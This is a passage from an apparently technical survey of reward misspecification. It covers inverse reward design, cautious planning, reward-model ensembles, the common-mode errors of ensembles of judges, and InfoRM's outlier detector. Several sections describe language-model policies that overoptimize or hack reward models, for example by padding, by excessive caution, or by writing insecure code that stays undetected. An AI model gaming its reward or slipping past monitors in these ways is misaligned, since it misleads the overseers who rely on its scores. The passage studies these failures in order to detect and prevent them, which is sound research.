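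If the intended lawn weight is −5, the bare route is worth −8 and the lawn route −14. With β at 1, the designer has a 99.8% chance of picking a reward that leads to the bare route. If the intended weight is 0, the lawn route is worth −4, and that chance is only 1.8%. The probability that the lawn weight is −5 therefore rises from 50% to 98%. The three heat weights keep a probability of one third each, because no training route crossed hot ground, so heat made no difference to how well the designer's choice worked.

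The same inference can also provide evidence that a feature is harmless. Suppose another training map has a 4-step route with 2 shaded squares and an 8-step route in full sun. The designed reward doesn't mention shade, so the robot takes the shaded route. If the intended weight on shade could be −5, 0 or 5, the probability that it is −5 falls from 33% to about 0.12%, because a designer who disliked shade would have had to penalize it to get good behavior on this map. Features trained to predict the designed reward would tend to discard information about both shade and heat, but inverse reward design provides evidence that shade is harmless and none about heat.

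### Planning for the worst candidate

In deployment, the robot has to choose between a 4-step route with 2 hot squares and an 8-step route on cool ground.

| Intended weight on heat | Worth of the hot route | Worth of the cool route |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| 5 | 6 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −14 | −8 |

A robot that maximizes the average reward across the candidates takes the hot route. This is equivalent to planning with a single reward, their mean, so it ignores how much the candidates disagree. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of candidates and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward, which here is the cool one. They use the disagreement for planning, but it could also serve as a novelty score, since the candidates differ by 20 points on the hot route and agree on the cool one.

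The planner can pick one worst-case candidate reward function for the whole route or a separate one for each step. Picking separately is more cautious, and it worked much better in the tests in "Inverse Reward Design". The paper suggests that this is because the sample of candidates is small. A single candidate for the whole route must penalize every dangerous terrain at once, and the sample may not contain one that does.

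A larger sample makes the robot more cautious, because the sample is more likely to include improbable candidates. The candidate that penalizes shade has a probability of only 0.12%, but it would appear in about 12% of samples of 100 candidates and in 71% of samples of 1,000.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world in which a robot crosses different kinds of terrain to reach a target. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured the share of test runs in which the robot entered a lava square, and compared it with the share for a robot that took the designed reward literally.

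In the first condition, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. No training map contained lava, so the weight on the lava indicator did not affect the robot's behavior in training. The literal robot could drive through lava, while the robot that used inverse reward design went around it.

The second condition tested what happens when a correlation from training breaks. The robot had two sensors, and each reported whether a square was grass, dirt or target. They always agreed in training, but in the test one reported lava as grass and the other reported it as the target. A literal robot whose reward relied on the sensor that reported a target might head for the lava. But a reward that relied on the other sensor would have worked equally well in training, so inverse reward design kept both rewards as candidates. The worst-case planner therefore preferred a target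 that both sensors reported as one, and it entered the lava less often than the literal robot did. An agent in CoinRun that treated "reach the coin" and "reach the wall" as rival candidates would have had a similar reason for doubt when the coin moved.

Both conditions give the robot convenient features. In the first, someone has already built a lava detector and only forgotten to attach a penalty to it. The third condition removes this help. Each terrain produces observations of 50 numbers, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and variance, and no single number indicates lava. The designer wants to give 1 point for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, but has to do so through the observations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two ways:

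- Raw observations: they collected 1,000 examples of the three known terrains and fitted a linear function that predicts the points from the 50 numbers.
- Classifier outputs: they trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and attached the points to the labels.

Inverse reward design avoided lava nearly as well when the reward was defined on raw observations as when it was defined on explicit indicators. When the reward was defined on classifier outputs, both inverse reward design and the robot that took the reward literally entered lava much more often.

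### Why the classifier made lava harder to avoid

The literal robot does worse because the classifier has to give lava one of its existing labels. When a map has several lava squares, there is a good chance the classifier labels at least one as the target, and that square then attracts the robot.

Inverse reward design performs worse for a different reason. Its candidate rewards are linear functions of the raw observations, even when the designed reward uses labels. To explain the designer's choice, the method has to find linear functions that reproduce behavior based on a nonlinear classifier, and also work out which weights remain uncertain. Finding such functions is much easier when the designed reward is itself linear in the raw observations.

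The experiment changes the inputs to the designed reward, while the candidate rewards can still use everything the sensors record. If the candidates also used only labels, the result would probably be even worse. Every candidate would assign lava labeled as dirt the same value as dirt, so the robot would have no disagreement to detect.

The 50 numbers help because they leave much about the weights undetermined. The averages of three terrains differ along at most two directions, so training mainly constrains the weights along those two. The average for lava almost certainly differs along some of the other directions, where the candidates' weights can still vary.

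Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method would probably fail if the robot saw each terrain as a color made of red, green and blue, because no linear reward on three numbers is likely to come close to the intended one. A small calculation shows how bad this could be. Let the target be yellow (1, 1, 0), grass green (0, 1, 0), dirt brown (0.6, 0.3, 0) and lava red (1, 0, 0). The only linear reward that gives the designer's points to the three known terrains is

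1.2 × red + 0.6 × green − 0.8

apart from an unknown weight on blue, which none of these colors contains. This reward gives lava 0.4 points, four times as many as dirt. Every candidate that fits the known terrains agrees on that figure, so the robot would drive into the lava without any doubt.

Heat can cause the same mistake. The worked example counts dangerously hot squares as a separate feature. Suppose the robot instead records temperature as a single number, and its training routes crossed both cool and warm ground without harm. Linear inference would give temperature a weight close to 0, and that weight would also apply to ground hot enough to ruin the battery. A reward function that could change abruptly at high temperatures would leave the reward for very hot ground uncertain, but such flexible functions are harder to infer.

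### Gold, dusk and the zero point

Lavaland's test maps contained nothing that was both new and harmless. A robot that avoided everything unfamiliar would have scored perfectly, so the results can't show whether the method separates relevant changes from irrelevant ones.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that worst-case planning avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. A robot that has never seen a pot of gold will steer around it as if it were lava. This imbalance is partly justified because optimization tends to sacrifice the features that a reward leaves out, but it can make a robot useless. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) found that strongly cautious planners preferred to stay near their starting square, a problem Liampas calls "blindness to success". Subtracting a small penalty for uncertainty from the average reward worked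 better than planning for the worst case.

In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) measured how much reward agents that learn from demonstrations lose by being cautious. In a small example, the agent knew the reward of every square except one on a shortcut. When it planned with the average reward, the shortcut's value was 8.0 and the detour's was 5.2. Subtracting two standard deviations lowered the shortcut's value to 2.7, so the agent took the detour.

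They then tested the agent on 100 random grid worlds, with random behavior scored as 0 and the best possible behavior as 100. The agent scored 70.8 with average-case planning and 66.9 when it planned for the worst 10% of candidate rewards. Its average score under those worst candidates rose only from 49.0 to 49.7. A slower method that samples the candidates more accurately did better. With that method, planning for the worst candidates changed the overall score from 75.4 to 75.8 and raised the worst-case score from 59.9 to 62.1. These differences are small compared with the statistical error, but they suggest that the benefit of cautious planning depends on how well the agent estimates its uncertainty.

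Worst-case planning also depends on each feature's zero point, which is arbitrary. Suppose the weight on heat is either −1 or 1, and the sensor reads 3 on hot ground and 0 on cool ground. The worst-case rewards are −3 for hot ground and 0 for cool ground, so the robot picks cool ground. If someone resets the sensor to read 0 on hot ground and −3 on cool ground, the worst cases swap and the robot picks hot ground, even though the ground hasn't changed. Planning with average rewards would rank the two the same way before and after the reset.

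Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measure features relative to a reference point, and they compared several. Using the robot's starting square encourages the robot to stay put when it is very unsure. Using the average features of its behavior in training worked best in Lavaland. They suspect this is because the test maps resembled the training maps closely enough for the robot to find a familiar kind of route.

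The reference point matters a great deal at dusk. Suppose the robot has only ever worked in daylight, so the weight on darkness could still be −5, 0 or 5. If the reference point is the training average, every square now counts as dark, and in the worst case each step loses 6 points instead of 1. The 8-step bare route is then worth −48 and the 4-step route across 2 squares of lawn −34. The robot drives over the lawn, although it is quite sure that the lawn is bad, because a hypothetical penalty for darkness outweighs the penalty for lawn.

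When darkness is measured relative to the starting square, which is just as dark as the others, it cancels out and the robot stays off the lawn. But measuring this way also cancels out any danger already present at the start. A robot that starts on hot asphalt would treat equally hot asphalt as normal.

Inverse reward design can dismiss a nuisance feature, such as brightness at dusk, only if the feature varied in training and gave the designer a chance to object. Otherwise its weight is as uncertain as the weight on lava. If the weights on brightness and heat have the same prior spread and training constrained neither, a shift of 4 units in brightness creates more disagreement than a shift of 3 units in heat. The robot then ranks the two shifts in the same order as distance in raw observations did. With camera images, training may leave thousands of pixel weights unconstrained.

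### Getting the missing evidence

One option is to ask the designer, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected to be essential. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a traveler who trains an assistant to buy flights. She dislikes overnight flights but forgets to say so, because the assistant never wrongly picks one in training. Her reward therefore reveals only which flight she likes best. The assistant can learn more by asking her to choose between two rewards, one that would lead it to buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would lead it to buy an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her favorite, but her answer shows how much she minds flying overnight.

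The method picks the question whose answer is expected to be most informative. In tests with simulated designers, as few as five questions, even random ones with few options, led to better choices in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design did. But the questions concern behavior in the training environment, and Mindermann and colleagues note that the method still can't infer the weight of a feature that is absent there, as lava was.

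The designer therefore needs to see more environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets people write a separate reward for each environment, then infers one intended reward from all of them. In two user studies, this took 51.4% less time on average than writing a single reward for every environment, and the gap between the resulting behavior and the best possible behavior was 69.8% smaller. The method helped most when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. However, the robot plans with the average of the candidate rewards, so it would ignore any remaining doubt about heat.

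In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot chooses the next environment to show the designer, picking one where the designer's answer would best narrow down the candidate rewards. In a simulated driving task, this method found failures that a simple measure of difficulty missed, including a crash on a nearly empty road. Fourteen robotics experts also designed rewards, and their cars broke the fewest rules when the robot had chosen the environments.

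When a designer adds a feature, He and Dragan's method uses all the earlier rewards to infer the weights again with that feature included. This suits a designer who sees a robot on hot asphalt and realizes that temperature matters. But the robot can propose only environments that its simulator can produce. He and Dragan warn that if deployment is drastically different from those environments, the robot may still fail in ways nobody anticipated.

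Liampas moves the questions into deployment, where the robot groups the environments it meets into batches, asks about each batch, and plans cautiously in the meantime. In one experiment, every new batch introduced features that earlier batches lacked. A simulated designer had to give about 40 answers before the robot behaved optimally, compared with 30 or fewer when all the features were present from the start. The robot's feature list already had an entry for each new feature, set to 0 until the feature appeared, so the experiment is closer to the version of Lavaland with a lava indicator than to the version without one.

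Asking the designer questions also helps the robot learn which changes it can ignore. If it hesitates at dusk, the designer can tell it that darkness is harmless. The designer has to answer once for each harmless change, which is manageable for a short list of features but not for thousands of pixels.

### Larger problems and the choice of candidates

The original method solves a planning problem for every reward it tests, so many researchers instead use an ensemble of reward models, which takes less computation. Bajgar and colleagues avoid most of the planning by first estimating the long-term value of each action and then calculating the rewards from those values. Their agent learned two Atari games from pixels and 20 demonstrations of each. It scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, close to the 20.0 and 740 of a leading method that doesn't measure uncertainty.

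Learning from pixels required specifying in advance which images should have similar rewards. For Pong, small patches of the image made up 45% of this similarity, movement between frames another 45%, and the overall layout and individual pixels the rest. In this kind of model, uncertainty about reward grows as an image becomes less similar to the ones in the data. Choosing a similarity measure is therefore another way of choosing a representation. If lighting changes the patches a lot, a dim image will have an uncertain reward. The Atari tests measured how well the agent imitated an expert and did not include unfamiliar images of this sort.

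Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, define the candidates without inferring them from a designer's choice. They start with a reference policy that the designer trusts, and consider every reward that has a correlation of r with the designed reward in the situations this policy visits. The agent then plans for the worst of them. Up to constants that don't affect the plan, the worst case is

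r·A − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − A²)

where A is the agent's average designed reward, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. χ² measures how far the situations the agent visits depart from those the reference policy visits. It is 0 if the two match, and it has no upper limit if the agent goes somewhere the reference policy never went, because a candidate can make such a place arbitrarily bad.

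This penalty is effectively a novelty score. It catches omitted features without anyone listing them, but it also penalizes a room with new wallpaper, because the reference policy never went there. Liu and colleagues recognize that planning against so many candidate rewards may make the agent too cautious. Their second version therefore considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, so it ignores wallpaper unless wallpaper is one of those features.

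They tested both versions in simulations that included traffic control and pandemic policy. The designed reward for the pandemic omitted political costs, which had a large weight in the true reward. The version with known features did best under the worst rewards built from the features in the designed reward. When the researchers included features that the designed reward omitted, the version with known features did worse, while the unrestricted version did almost as well as before.

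## Disagreement and latent distance in learned reward models

Training an ensemble of reward models produces a set of candidate rewards with less computation than inverse reward design. The designer trains several models on the same data and uses the spread of their scores for an input, called ensemble disagreement, as a novelty score. This measures novelty in the output rather than in the features, so new wallpaper triggers an alarm only if it makes the models assign different rewards from one another.

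Most research on these ensembles concerns language models. Engineers usually build a reward model by taking a language model pretrained on a large body of text and replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then fine-tune it on people's choices between two responses to the same prompt, using the preference formula from the robot-feeding experiments. The reward model scores the responses of another language model, called the policy. In best-of-n, engineers generate n responses and keep the one with the highest score. They can also use reinforcement learning to train the policy to write high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty on its KL divergence from the starting policy.

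Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that both methods favor responses unlike the ones people compared, so the reward model has to extrapolate. This often leads to overoptimization, where the score keeps rising while quality falls, as on the recommendation website.

### Reward uncertainty in a linear model

A linear model shows exactly which changes should make an ensemble disagree. Let the reward of an option be w·x, where x lists its features. In comparison i, the features of the two options differ by dᵢ. To keep the algebra simple, suppose people report how much better one option is, instead of only choosing it, so that each answer is

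yᵢ = w·dᵢ + noise

where the noise has variance σ². Before any comparisons, each weight has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. Bayes' rule multiplies the Gaussian densities, which adds their exponents:

−½ [λ wᵀw + (1/σ²) Σ (yᵢ − w·dᵢ)²]

The terms that are quadratic in w add up to −½ wᵀAw, where

A = λI + (1/σ²) Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ

The weights therefore have covariance A⁻¹ after the comparisons. If a new option differs from a familiar one by x, the variance of the difference in their rewards is

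xᵀA⁻¹x

This variance has the same form as the squared Mahalanobis distance, with A⁻¹ in place of Σ⁻¹. It doesn't contain the answers yᵢ, so it depends on which options people compared but not on which they preferred.

Suppose the delivery robot learns from 100 comparisons, with λ and σ² both equal to 1. In each comparison, the two routes differ by one unit in greenness and one in brightness, but not in heat. The differences in greenness and brightness are uncorrelated across comparisons. The diagonal entries of A are then 101 for greenness, 101 for brightness and 1 for heat.

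| Change | Variance with heat in the representation | Variance without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lawn: greenness up by 3 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Dusk: brightness down by 4 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Hot ground: heat up by 3 | 9 | 0 |

When the representation includes heat, hot ground has far more variance than dusk, as a designer would hope. In the first robot example, dusk had the larger squared distance, 16 compared with 9 for hot ground. The order changes here because the comparisons have established the weight on brightness but provide no information about heat. If the representation omits heat, the formula gives no variance, because there is no heat weight to be uncertain about.

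The good result at dusk depends on people having compared routes in different light. If both routes in every comparison came from the same time of day, brightness would cancel, its entry in A would be 1, and dusk would have a variance of 16. This uncertainty would not affect a choice between two routes on the same evening, but it would set off a detector that compares evening with noon.

Comparisons of language model responses only determine differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) explains that adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change which response the reward model prefers. Two members of an ensemble can learn different constants, so their scores can differ even when they agree on the responses' relative quality. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with a small penalty that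 pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

Constants of this kind may explain part of a result in Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*. Ten reward models trained with the same data and settings gave widely different scores to one plain answer about who created Superman.

### How training removes the disagreement

An ordinary ensemble doesn't reproduce the variance in the table, even when its representation includes heat. Engineers usually train each member by gradient descent with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. No comparison involves a difference in heat, so the data never push on the heat weight, and each step changes it only by

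w ← (1 − ηλ)w

where η is the step size and λ the strength of the decay. After t steps, the weight is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ times its starting value. If ηλ is 0.001, 5,000 steps reduce it to 0.7% of that value. Suppose the members' heat weights started with a standard deviation of 1. Their rewards for hot ground would have differed by a standard deviation of 3 before training, and afterwards they differ by only 0.02. Every member now treats heat as harmless, and the ensemble raises no alarm.

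Weight decay corresponds to the Gaussian prior in the Bayesian calculation, which is why both use λ. But training finds only the most probable weights, so it loses the spread around them. If the members of a linear ensemble train on the same data until they converge, they end up with identical weights.

Engineers often use bootstrapping, which trains each ensemble member on a different random sample of the data, to keep the members' predictions different. In one respect this makes disagreement a worse sign of novelty, because the members still disagree slightly about greenness, which appears many times in the data, but agree completely about heat, which never varies in it.

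In the linear case, the designer can easily fix this by shrinking each member's weights towards their own random starting values instead of towards zero. The heat weights then keep their original spread. If the designer also adds fresh noise to each member's copy of the answers, the members' weights have exactly the covariance A⁻¹. Neural networks are harder to analyze because they learn their features as well as their weights. An unfamiliar input can push those features in different directions in different members, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the members will disagree about a feature the comparisons never tested.

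### Early experiments with language models

In the first tests on language models, disagreement was a weak predictor of error. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, started every member of an ensemble from the same pretrained model, with a different random last layer, and fine-tuned each one on a random half of a set of comparisons between summaries. To measure the members' errors exactly, they generated the training labels from the predictions of an oracle, a reward model trained on all the human comparisons.

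Gleave and Irving found that the rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with 3 members and only 0.36 with 42. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13% of the variation in error. They also used an ensemble to choose 4,096 human comparisons for training, and choosing those with the most disagreement worked no better than choosing at random. They suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model.

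Disagreement was more useful as a penalty during optimization. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and used a much larger reward model in place of people. They tried the average of the five scores, the lowest of the five, and a penalized average:

average score − λ × variance of the scores

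Here λ sets the penalty's strength. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the ensembles improved final quality by up to about 30% over a single reward model. When the researchers mislabeled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate human disagreement, the improvement reached about 75%. With those noisy labels, optimizing the plain average still led to overoptimization, but the two cautious methods avoided it.

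In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods needed only a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered the policy's final quality.

Coste and colleagues also tracked the members' disagreement during training. With noisy labels, it rose about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized the plain average, but only about 20% when the policy optimized the penalized average. An unpenalized policy therefore drifts into regions where the members disagree, which a detector could pick up.

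*Helping or Herding?* reached less optimistic conclusions using human comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted more varied ensemble members, so they pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on new comparisons from the same source, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

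On a summarization task, the best-of-n summary beat one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared a pretraining run, and 90% with five from separate runs, as judged by a larger reward model. Pretraining five models takes a lot of computation, and even an ordinary ensemble uses extra memory and processing. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) therefore tries to estimate uncertainty from one trained reward model. One option would be to apply the quadratic form from the linear case to a single model's internal features.

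### When every member makes the same mistake

Even in ensembles with separate pretraining runs, all the reward models sometimes rewarded the same flaws. In the preference comparisons for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists, but after reinforcement learning, about half of the policy's responses were. Summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much of the original text. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead rewarded factual accuracy, the summaries got shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong.

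They explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close comparisons but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. This can happen in the linear model. Suppose people slightly prefer longer summaries, and the members' weights on length average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.02. For a summary 20 standard deviations longer than average, the members' rewards average 4, with a standard deviation of only 0.4.

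Subtracting half the variance, as Coste and colleagues did for best-of-n, reduces the reward of this summary by only 0.08. The penalized reward would keep rising with length until the summary was 500 standard deviations longer than usual, far beyond the length at which readers would stop reading. The members' weights are accurate for ordinary summaries, but every member's reward keeps increasing with length even after the extra length stops being useful.

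Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze such mistakes mathematically. A judge, in their terms, is any reward model or language model that scores responses. Leaving aside constants that don't affect the choice between responses, judge j gives a response the score

rⱼ = q + c + uⱼ

where q is the true quality, c is an error that all the judges share, and uⱼ is an error specific to judge j. The shared part is the common-mode error. If these errors are independent and average zero, and there are J judges, then

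variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u)

Disagreement here means the average squared difference between each judge's score and the panel's mean score. The shared error moves every score by the same amount, so subtracting the mean removes it, and it does not appear in the second formula. The table compares two panels of five judges.

| Shared variance | Individual variance | Expected disagreement | Variance of the average's error |
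|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A single judge has an error variance of 1 in both panels. The panel whose members disagree ten times as much has less than a quarter of the other panel's error variance, because its members' mistakes largely cancel. The other panel's judges are together only as accurate as about 1.09 independent judges, and adding more of them could never bring the panel's error variance below 0.9.

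Optimization exploits the error that remains after averaging. Afrin and Shihab prove that if the policy writes K responses and keeps the one with the highest average score, that score overstates the response's quality by at most √(2v ln K) in expectation, where v is the variance of the average's error. The proof assumes that very large errors are no more common than under a Gaussian. With 32 responses, the bound is about 2.5 for the panel that usually agrees and 1.2 for the one that often disagrees.

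### Why scores alone can't reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic can recover the shared error from the judges' scores without further assumptions. For any function h of the responses that averages zero, adding h to the true quality and subtracting it from the shared error leaves every judge's score unchanged. Five reward models that all give a hot route 4 points too many therefore produce the same scores as five accurate models in a world where the hot route deserves those points.

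An omitted feature causes this kind of error. If none of the reward models represent heat, they all overrate hot ground by the same amount. Adding more models that also omit heat would make the agreement look more convincing without revealing the error.

Training methods that take uncertainty into account can also miss errors that reward models share. Banerjee and colleagues penalize a policy for departing from its starting point, with a larger penalty where the reward is more uncertain. They treat each estimated reward as the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise, and prove that their method is no more likely than ordinary training to leave the policy worse than it started. In an example with three possible responses, this risk fell from 39% to 0.15%. The theorem uses the full variance of the error, but in one experiment they estimated the variance from the spread of ten reward models,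 which leaves out any error the ten share.

To measure shared error, a designer has to compare the judges with something outside the panel, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. An exact check of a mathematical answer is a good anchor, but most tasks don't allow such a check. Another reward model can serve instead, but subtracting its score from every judge's score introduces the same noise into all the results, and that noise looks just like error the judges share.

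Two anchors with independent errors solve this problem in theory. The designer measures each judge's error against both anchors and takes the covariance of the two sets of measurements, in which the anchors' noise cancels on average. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, one noisy anchor gave an estimate of 1.626, while two gave 0.623.

### Audits of real judges

Afrin and Shihab tested panels drawn from five reward models in three families, with a sixth reward model as the anchor. A panel of four was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges. They also cite a study in which nine language models from seven families were equivalent to about two. Noise in the anchor inflates the measured shared error, so the reward models may be somewhat more independent than the 1.5 estimate suggests.

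Larger panels of judges still helped. When the policy chose the best of 32 responses, using four judges instead of one reduced the overstatement of quality from 1.19 to 0.80 with one small language model writing the responses, and from 1.27 to 0.69 with another. The quality gap between the chosen response and the best available one shrank less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. These figures compare one selection of judges with another, so some of the difference may come from which judges were selected.

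A second audit avoided that problem by testing all 31 panels of the five reward models. It used school mathematics problems, for which a program could check the answers. Averaging all five scores selected a correct answer for 10% of the 120 test problems, about 2.8 percentage points better than using one reward model. A correct answer was among the 32 candidates for 36.7% of the problems. No alternative to a plain average was reliably better at picking correct answers, including one that penalized disagreement. The model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right, so the audit is weak evidence about panels that judge stronger models.

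Finding two good anchors may be the hardest part outside mathematics. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families that they had kept out of the panels. The models' scores correlated at 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one model must have been a poor measure of quality on the open-ended prompts, but the scores don't show which one.

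Another approach is to update the reward model as the policy changes. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that the policy's deeper layers carry information about people's preferences, so they added the policy's internal features to the reward model's inputs. This raised the policy's win rate on a standard dialogue test by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points. However, the updates use no new human judgments. For each prompt, the method treats the response with the highest current reward as better and the response with the lowest as worse. If the reward model ranks the two incorrectly, the update reinforces its mistake.

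### A bottleneck for preference-relevant features

Distance in feature space can reveal errors that disagreement misses. A summary 20 standard deviations longer than average has a squared distance of 400 from length alone, however closely the reward models agree about it. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend that future work use methods that explicitly represent distance from the training data.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model called InfoRM to keep only features that help predict people's preferences. Let X be the pair of responses, S the features that the model extracts from them, and Y the person's choice. Training aims to maximize

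I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards features that predict the choice. The second penalizes any other information about the responses, and β sets the strength of this penalty. InfoRM thus tries to filter out length and style by limiting information, whereas the causal methods described earlier use specially constructed comparisons.

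Mutual information is hard to calculate, so InfoRM uses an approximation. For each feature, an encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and training adds random noise of that size. A small network then predicts the reward from the noisy features. The penalty for each feature is its KL divergence from a standard Gaussian:

½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

The penalty is zero when μ is 0 and s is 1. The feature is then pure noise and carries no information about the response. Suppose the encoder instead preserves some quality of the responses, so that μ varies with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and s is 0.1. The penalty then averages about 2.3 per response, before multiplying by β. Training will preserve this quality only if the feature improves the predictions of people's choices enough to outweigh the penalty.

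To detect overoptimization, Miao and colleagues collect responses from the policy before reinforcement learning and calculate the mean and covariance of the responses' features. They then measure each later response's squared Mahalanobis distance from that mean and flag the response if a chi-squared test gives a p-value below a cut-off such as 0.01. An engineer can monitor the share of flagged responses, called the Mahalanobis outlier probability, to decide when to stop training.

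### What the outliers were

Miao and colleagues tested this on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using prompts from 15 datasets. They had GPT-4 label a response as hacked if it showed a known sign of overoptimization, such as excessive caution, wandering off the question, or padding and repetition. Among responses written after reinforcement learning, the hacked ones lay much further from the starting policy's responses than the rest did. When the policy trained on an ordinary reward model, the share of outliers started low and rose sharply later. GPT-4's ratings of the responses fell late in training.

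The same outlier test did not work well with an ordinary reward model's features. The responses were more scattered in that space, and the outliers often weren't hacked. This comparison relies on plots of the two feature spaces, so it doesn't show how many more hacked responses InfoRM would catch at a given false-alarm rate. Within InfoRM's features, Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked responses from normal ones, but Euclidean and cosine distance did not.

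InfoRM was also somewhat more accurate than an ordinary reward model on unfamiliar comparisons. With Llama2-7B, its accuracy on RewardBench was 68.7%, against 64.9% for the ordinary model, while the two were almost equal on comparisons like those in training. On prompts that test harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with InfoRM in 54.3% of cases and the policy trained on the average of an ensemble in 11.8%, with ties in the rest.

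The bottleneck did not prevent overoptimization by itself. With the Qwen2.5-7B model on harmlessness prompts, the policy trained with InfoRM won 29.7% of comparisons against one trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty, and lost 37.8%. When Miao and colleagues reduced the reward during training by a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance, the InfoRM policy won 33.9% and lost 27.1%.

The tests used GPT-4 to look for kinds of overoptimization that researchers already knew, so they provide little evidence about whether the detector catches unfamiliar ones. The detector also uses the starting policy as its reference point, not good behavior, so a new kind of response that people would love might be as much of an outlier as a bad one. However, most of the normal responses in these tests stayed close to the reference.

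### Features that the comparisons never tested

A more basic objection is that the bottleneck discards whatever the comparisons never tested. If the delivery robot's training routes never differ in heat, heat can't help predict which route people prefer. Preserving it would add a penalty of 2.3β per route without improving the predictions, so an ideal encoder would merge hot and cool ground, as bisimulation did.

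The same could happen with text. Suppose people compare computer programs by reading them and never check for security holes. Their comparisons then don't train the bottleneck to keep information about security. A policy that learned to write neat but insecure programs could stay close to the starting policy in InfoRM's features while the programs became steadily more dangerous.

The hacked responses that InfoRM detected are different because the policy took caution and detail, which people often reward, too far. These responses belong in the same cell as the bed of lettuce, where an input to the designed reward goes beyond its usual range. InfoRM's outlier test is well suited to that cell, even when every member of an ensemble extrapolates in the same wrong direction. It offers much less protection in the omitted-feature cell.

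In practice, an encoder rarely discards information completely, and an unfamiliar input may shift the encoder's features by accident. A designer can also choose a smaller β, which weakens the pressure to discard untested features, whether or not they are relevant.

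## Finding omitted features without flagging every change

Information about an omitted feature has to come from outside the designed reward, for example from a person who notices the problem, a language model trained on text about it, or data from the new environment.

### Teaching a robot a missing feature

Suppose the delivery robot is about to take a 4-step route over hot asphalt, and its owner pushes it onto an 8-step route over cool ground. Neither route crosses grass, so a reward that depends only on distance and greenness can't explain the push. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2020) uses this kind of mismatch to detect missing features.

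Their robot assumes that a person chooses a correction τ with probability proportional to exp(β·R(τ)), where R is the robot's current reward and β measures how well that reward explains the person's choices. If the reward subtracts 1 point per step, the longer route scores 4 points lower. A person choosing between the two routes would pick the longer one 1.8% of the time if β were 1 and half the time if β were 0, so the push toward the longer route is evidence that β is low. When the estimate of β falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature.

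The person does this with feature traces, movements that start where the feature is strong and end where it is weak. To teach a robot arm to keep a cup away from a laptop, for example, the person starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away in several directions. The feature should weaken along each trace, so every pair of points in it is a training example. A trace of 39 points, the average length in the experiments, gives 741 pairs. A neural network learns to predict which point in each pair has more of the feature. The robot then uses the original push to set the feature's weight.

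Bobu and colleagues compared learning from traces with learning the whole reward from demonstrations. In three tasks with one unknown feature each, the rewards learned from traces were closer to the true reward at every amount of data they tried. Twelve people new to the method also taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces per feature. The errors in their features were much closer to an expert's than to an untrained network's.

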